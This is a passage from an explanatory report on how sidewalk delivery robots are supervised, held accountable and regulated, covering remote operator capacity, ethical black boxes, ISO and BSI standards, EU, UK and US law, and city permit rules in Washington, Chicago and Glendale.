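Even a 0.8% share for operators can matter, because on a one-kilometre trip it amounts to 8 metres, about the width of a small street. A robot could travel the other 99.2% alone and still need a person for the most dangerous part. Practice varies between companies, and Starship says its robots need nobody on standby within their set conditions.

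Remote operators make mistakes too, as Coco's did when steering a robot into a bus shelter. Some problems, such as a robot stuck on a kerb ramp, need someone on the spot to lift it, and that help takes minutes to arrive at best. When Coco expanded to Britain, it hired a contractor, Tyred, to handle emergency call-outs as well as charging, cleaning and repairs (Musa, 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*).

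Remote staff at driverless-taxi companies may only advise the car, but they can still fall behind, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

An arrangement that works on most days can fail like this because many robots may need help at once. Suppose one operator looks after 20 robots, and each needs a minute of help per hour. The operator is busy for about 20 minutes an hour, so roughly one call in three has to wait, usually for less than a minute. If a power cut makes all 20 robots call at once, the average wait is nine and a half minutes and the last robot waits 19.

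Sharing operators between robots helps on an ordinary day, because a robot can call whichever operator is free, but it doesn't help when a power cut affects the whole fleet. With ten operators and 200 robots, the last robots still wait 19 minutes. Companies can hire more operators, but it would be cheaper to give robots a fixed response to events that will affect them all, such as a dead traffic light, and let them call an operator only if something else is wrong.

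Operators are useful when a robot can wait for an answer without putting anyone in danger or difficulty. Otherwise, the robot needs to do something acceptable before anyone answers, so its designers must choose that fallback in advance.

### Who is in control, and who answers for the result?

An operator may supervise a company's robots on every shift without really controlling them. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that someone involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what happens.

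Neither condition requires a person to watch the robot continuously. A robot that reliably keeps ramps clear because its designers wanted it to could meet both, even on a street where it has no connection. If it blocks ramps, it fails the tracking condition even when an operator is watching the video, because it isn't responding to someone's need to get past.

The tracing requirement is harder to satisfy when one person is responsible for twenty robots. An operator who takes control two seconds before a collision may have little idea of what led to it. The operator is the easiest person to blame, but a manager decided how many robots they would watch, and an engineer decided when the robot would alert them.

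Blaming the robot would be worse. Moor notes that people can treat a robot as the cause of a problem and repair or reprogram it, but that maintenance gives the injured person nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield say that responsibility must always lie with human beings. Formosa and Ryan take seriously the worry that a robot's independence could leave neither its developer nor its owner fully responsible for what it does. They think regulation can fill this gap by making the manufacturer or owner legally responsible, much as the law can hold people responsible for dogs they don't fully control. They also discuss a proposal to require insurance for everyone who uses a driverless car.

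The responsibility gap seems small for a delivery robot. The company sets the robot's priorities, chooses its routes and decides how many operators to employ, so it is reasonable for the company to answer for the result even if no employee foresaw it. Formosa and Ryan mention that some people will still want to see an individual punished. That may be a reason to investigate whether someone was careless, but not to pick an operator to punish.

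Insurance does little for people who weren't injured. Someone stuck behind a robot for three changes of the traffic lights has no medical bill to claim for and may have no evidence of the delay, so they need a record of what the robot did.

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work out what happened, and in 2017 Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent, called an ethical black box. Rakow and colleagues' account of conflict suggests that it should record the robot's goals, its beliefs about its surroundings, and its actions. For a blocked ramp, that would include whether the robot detected the wheelchair, which plans it considered and how it scored them, when it called an operator, and how long the operator took to answer.

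With that record, an investigator could distinguish failures that look the same to a bystander. If the robot detected the wheelchair but scored waiting as the better plan, the fault was in the weights its designers chose. If it called for help and nobody answered for a minute, the company had too few staff or the connection was poor. If it never detected the wheelchair, the log of its beliefs would show an empty ramp, and only the original sensor data could reveal the mistake.

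Keeping everything a robot records would mean storing video of everyone who walks past. The robot could instead overwrite its video every few minutes and save a clip only when it has stopped on a ramp, called an operator or touched someone. Bystanders would also need a quick way to have a clip saved, such as texting a number shown on the robot's side, with an equivalent for people who can't read it. Otherwise the robot would save nothing about encounters it failed to recognise, and a complaint might be the only evidence of them.

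## What do standards and laws require beyond physical safety?

Many companies won't fit a robot with a recorder that saves a clip whenever a bystander complains unless they have to, because it would cost money and might prove the company was at fault. Standards can rarely force them to, because following standards is usually voluntary. Laws and city permits can, but most were written to deal with injuries, personal data or cars, and none of these quite covers a robot that blocks a kerb ramp.

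### The safety standard and its critics

ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014, is the main international safety standard for robots that serve people outside factories. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the standard lists hazards such as faulty autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice a robot, but it lists no ethical hazards.

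Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the standard falls short even on physical safety, because it lacks requirements to protect bystanders and implicitly assumes that public places present the same hazards as homes and offices. They say it overlooks crowds, social norms (including how much distance people keep from each other) and misbehaviour.

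Each of these can lead to an injury that a test in an empty room would miss. A robot that swerves around one person in a crowd may hit another. A robot that breaks a social norm can startle people into moving, as the airport cleaning robot did when a mother had to pull her child clear. Some people also kick robots or climb on them.

Even the data behind safety limits may not be valid for robots in public places. A spokesperson for BSI, the British standards body, raised this question in Raconteur's *What happens when your robots go haywire*, saying the data came from experiments on fit, healthy volunteers of working age.

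### Does the revised edition help bystanders?

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the revised standard, addresses only part of the criticism. It adds a clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, but its scope is still "limited primarily to human safety". Its clauses on collisions, mental stress and people's awareness of robots may help bystanders, but none of its headings mentions crowds, social norms or misbehaviour. A footnote tells manufacturers to consider whether some of the data they use suits elderly people and children, but only as "intended users" of the robot.

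The draft also excludes many of the robots people meet in public. It doesn't apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, to military or "public force" robots, or to cleaning robots that have their own standard. Self-driving cargo transporters also have a separate standard, which may exclude some delivery robots from the draft. The draft sets no road traffic requirements for the delivery robots it does cover, so it doesn't apply to them when they cross the street.

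BSI attributed the revision to the growing variety of service robots, each with its own hazards, and to the limits of the parts manufacturers can buy, so protecting bystanders doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In June 2026 ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval, although the testing firm Intertek was already advertising a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026". The final wording may differ from the 2024 draft.

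*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports "few, if any, applicable standards for robots in public spaces", so engineers have to improvise. For a robot in a public library, the benchmark's organisers used the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and an ISO document written for industrial robots that share a workspace with people.

### Standards for ethics and pavements

BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. *Robot Accident Investigation* calls it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It describes ethical hazards, including psychological and social as well as physical ones, and gives guidance on reducing the risk from each (BSI, 2023).

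A designer using the standard for the kerb ramp would list "robot traps someone in the road" and "robot makes someone turn back" as separate hazards, then assess and reduce them like any others. This makes access part of a process engineers already know. The hard part is estimating severity, because there is no agreed scale for having to turn back, as there is in medicine for a broken wrist. When BSI proposed the revision, it warned that the suggested remedies might not be enough in every situation.

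The ISO 4448 series is closer to a set of traffic rules for pavement robots. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) defines a bystander as someone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained regarding its task. It also introduces "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot must try to keep from bystanders. An authority sets this distance, and other distances can be multiples of it. If a city chose one metre, for example, a robot might have to stay three metres behind a person it was following but could pass another robot at half a metre.

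A city could therefore change how every fleet behaves by changing the minimum distance between robots and people. But a robot only has to *attempt* to keep that distance. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide leaves 90 centimetres, so it can't stay a metre away from anyone who passes. The city would still need a rule about whether the robot or the person should back up.

That rule may take a while. The first part of the series is an overview, and the other parts were still being developed when it was published. They are supposed to cover privacy, signals to pedestrians, behaviour on pavements and a "journey data recorder", which is similar to the ethical black box. In May 2024, the part on pavement behaviour was only a proposal to ISO, and in mid-2026 a part on planning journeys was still a working group's draft.

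Another proposal, ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, would test whether a robot can travel among people without affecting their behaviour, which existing safety tests don't measure. Testers would record how much real people changed speed as they walked around. A robot that avoided every collision because pedestrians swerved or stopped would do badly. The project was only at the ballot stage in October 2024.

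All these standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or permit requires them. In the EU, they can still have legal effect. If the European Commission formally recognises a standard for a particular law, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the EU's Machinery Regulation for this purpose. A company can comply another way, but then it has to show that its product meets those requirements.

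### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and covers most pavement robots, though not ordinary road cars. Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess and reduce its risks to anyone in the danger zone, including bystanders. The regulation goes slightly beyond injury by requiring designers to address psychological stress from interacting with the machine. Autonomous machines must also respond to people appropriately and be able to explain their planned actions to their operators, but not to bystanders, such as someone waiting at the bottom of a ramp.

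The AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to assess risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, check training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A pedestrian detector that often missed wheelchair users would be a problem under several of these duties.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as identifying people remotely from their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether software in a product is high-risk depends largely on whether it performs a safety function. The model that makes a robot stop for a person is therefore more likely to count than the one that decides where the robot should wait, even if the second routinely treats people unfairly.

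Data protection law already applies to the cameras. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the similar law in the UK, a company that films identifiable people has to:

- have a legal basis for filming, which on a street can hardly be everyone's consent;
- carry out an impact assessment first if it will systematically monitor public places on a large scale;
- collect only what it needs and delete it when it no longer needs it;
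- tell people about the filming when it happens, and let them ask for their footage.

For a designer, this means deciding, before building the storage, how long the robot will keep video, and blurring or discarding faces it doesn't need. A notice on the robot's side would inform sighted passers-by, but John, who worried about being watched when he couldn't watch back, would need another way to find out.

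### The UK and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car that regularly ran red lights on empty streets could be refused authorisation even if it never hurt anyone.

Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough. Parliament told them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until the final principles take effect, designers know the general standard but not how officials will apply it, for instance to a car that lowers total risk in a way that increases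 the risk to cyclists.

The Act deals with access mainly for passengers. A company with a permit to run a driverless taxi service must publish reports on how it meets the needs of older and disabled passengers. It has no similar duty to report on disabled pedestrians whose path its taxis block.

Disability law has much the same gap. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a city must keep kerb ramps and other accessible features usable, except during brief interruptions for maintenance or repairs. That exception doesn't cover a delivery robot blocking a ramp, but the duty falls on the city, and it is less clear what a delivery company owes to a disabled person who isn't its customer. The European Accessibility Act can require the company to make its ordering app accessible, but that doesn't help a disabled pedestrian whose path its robot blocks.

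American privacy law depends heavily on the state, since no general federal law resembles the GDPR. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Coco and Serve couldn't realistically get consent from everyone on a Chicago pavement, so their designers have to avoid face recognition. Ordinary video doesn't require this consent, because the Illinois law doesn't count photographs as biometric data.

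### What cities ask for

Cities can set conditions on how robots behave that national laws leave out, and Washington, D.C., has some of the most detailed. The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Act of 2018* set the basic rules, and the transport department's page *Personal Delivery Devices* summarises the permit conditions. The department gave permits to Serve and Coco in July 2026, as it announced in *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026).

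Chicago has allowed robots under a pilot programme that the City Council approved in 2022. According to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026), the Council must act for the pilot to continue past May 2027.

| | Value it mainly protects | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Physical safety, comfort | 10 mph at most | Walking pace, according to the companies |
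| Giving way | Access | Robots must always yield to pedestrians | Critics say the right of way is unclear |
| Fleet size | Access, shared space | 25 robots per company for the first three months, in zones of up to one square mile | About 100 robots citywide in March 2026; no expansion in the 1st Ward |
| Data for the city | Accountability | Each delivery's route, distance and duration, plus a heat map of routes | Complaints to the 311 line |
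| Incident reports | Physical safety, property | Collisions, injuries, damage, theft, vandalism and hacking | Injuries |

Washington's speed limit of ten miles an hour (4.5 metres per second) is well above the 2.8 metres per second at which volunteers in the hallway experiment were already less comfortable. The rule on giving way is stronger. Under the Act, robots have pedestrians' rights but must yield to "traffic", which includes people on foot and in wheelchairs.

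A duty to yield may still not get a robot off a ramp, because a company could argue that a robot standing motionless there is yielding. A wheelchair user blocked by the robot would have a stronger argument under another part of the Act, which bans robots from unreasonably interfering with traffic, though timing the obstruction would not settle whether it was unreasonable.

If a robot fails or loses its connection and the operator can't take over, the Act requires the robot to stop off the roadway and its owner to remove it promptly. A kerb ramp is off the roadway, so a robot could stop on one and still comply. The Act would protect access better if it also required the robot to stop clear of ramps and doorways.

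Complaint handling is weak too. Robots must display the company's contact details, and the department asks people to report illegal or dangerous behaviour to the company, though it also takes concerns directly. But companies don't have to tell the city when a robot merely blocks someone's way. A wheelchair user could complain to the company every week about a blocked ramp without the city hearing of it. The Act's list of reportable incidents also doesn't cover cameras or what companies do with the video.

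The most promising condition is Washington's requirement that every company pass a field test of how its robots interact with disabled pedestrians before receiving a permit. It is the only condition in the table or the permits that directly tests an encounter between a robot and a person. The department's announcement doesn't give the criteria for passing. Publishing them would let disabled residents judge whether the test covers the problems they face.

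### Ward limits and a moratorium

In Chicago's 1st Ward, Alderman Daniel La Spata held an online meeting in February 2026 and then surveyed residents about expanding Coco's robot delivery service. About 83% of respondents strongly disagreed with the expansion, and La Spata refused to allow it. The figure may not represent the ward, since people with strong feelings are more likely to respond, but it does show substantial opposition. Coco could keep operating in its existing area east of Wood Street, so nothing changed for pedestrians there. Hoodline notes that customers can opt out of robot delivery in their apps, but this does not help bystanders.

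Glendale, in Los Angeles County, went further that spring. According to *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* in Restaurant Business, its council voted 3–2 to pause the robots while it wrote rules. The city had no law against the robots and no ordinance on their speed, giving way, data, fleet size or reporting. Serve had operated there since January 2025, yet some council members didn't know how many robots there were or who ran them. One member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp.

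The mayor called the moratorium a knee-jerk reaction and wanted the city to study the robots first. Restaurants liked the robots, and council members mentioned less traffic and cheaper deliveries. Those benefits are real, but the city can't easily study a fleet whose size it doesn't know. A registration rule might have fixed that without stopping the service.

Virginia law gives delivery robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians and requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. The company Avride said it had added robots in Arlington, across the river from Washington, but declined to say how many, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026). Washington would have required Avride to state in its permit application how many robots it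 intended to operate.

### Limit where robots go, or how they behave?

Some people will conclude that cities should focus on keeping robots out of unsuitable places. Keeping robots off a narrow pavement prevents them from blocking it, even if their sensors work badly. An inspector can check a boundary on a map, but needs staged encounters to check how a robot's planning software treats wheelchair users. Limits on where robots can go and on fleet size also address crowding, which no individual robot can solve through its own behaviour.

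A city can also restrict where robots go to keep pavements accessible. The US Access Board, a federal agency, recommends a clear route at least 48 inches (about 1.2 metres) wide for pedestrians. To leave that much room beside a robot 60 centimetres wide, a city would have to keep robots off pavements with less than about 1.8 metres of usable width. This limit would protect wheelchair users without requiring robots to recognise wheelchairs.

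Privacy is harder to protect this way because cameras can record across a boundary. Keeping robots off the pavement outside a clinic would reduce filming of patients, but a robot across the street might still record them, so the company would also have to limit what its robots store.

Boundaries can also move the problem to another area. When Glendale paused the robots, Serve sent them to nearby parts of Los Angeles. The boundaries may also change over time. Washington's first pilot kept robots out of the Central Business District and allowed each company no more than five. The 2026 permits cover the core of the city and set an initial cap of 25 robots per company, so three companies working in the same area could have 75 robots there.

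Weight limits have loosened too. The pilot required robots to weigh less than 50 pounds without cargo, and the 2018 Act raised this to 90. A bill that advanced in July 2026 would raise it to 275 pounds, according to BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025). At the same speed, a 275-pound robot has about three times the kinetic energy of a 90-pound one, and it is much harder for a passer-by to drag off a ramp.

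Limits on where robots may operate don't settle who goes first within the permitted zone. Suppose one company's 25 robots each cross 40 streets a day, using a kerb ramp on each side. That is about 2,000 ramp uses a day, and if someone else needs the ramp at the same time in one of every thousand, that company's zone will have two conflicts a day. The city can't ban robots from ramps without stopping them from crossing streets, so it needs a rule for who goes first.

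The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) calls the rule "robots always give way" inadequate for the full range of robots that are coming, though the rule is a good start for lunch deliveries. An automated wheelchair carrying a passenger should presumably have the same priority as a manual one, and a robot bringing medicine to someone with a heart attack may not be able to wait. Exceptions give companies a reason to exaggerate how urgent their deliveries are, so a city would have to verify such claims. Until it can, it makes sense to grant exceptions only to emergency services and to robots that bystanders can see are carrying or guiding a person.

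Cities therefore need to keep robots off pavements where even one considerate robot would leave too little room, and to cap fleet sizes in areas where the problem is the number of robots. Elsewhere, a permit should state how quickly a robot has to clear a ramp and require the company to report when it doesn't. Charging the companies could also help. Cities are exploring ways to use revenue from robots to improve pavements, according to the news site Next City. However, a city that depends on the income may be slower to reduce the number of robots.

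Testing a robot's conduct once isn't enough, because a company can change the software in its whole fleet within weeks. A robot that passed Washington's field test in July might treat a wheelchair user differently by September. The city could require companies to repeat the test after any update that affects how their robots move around people.
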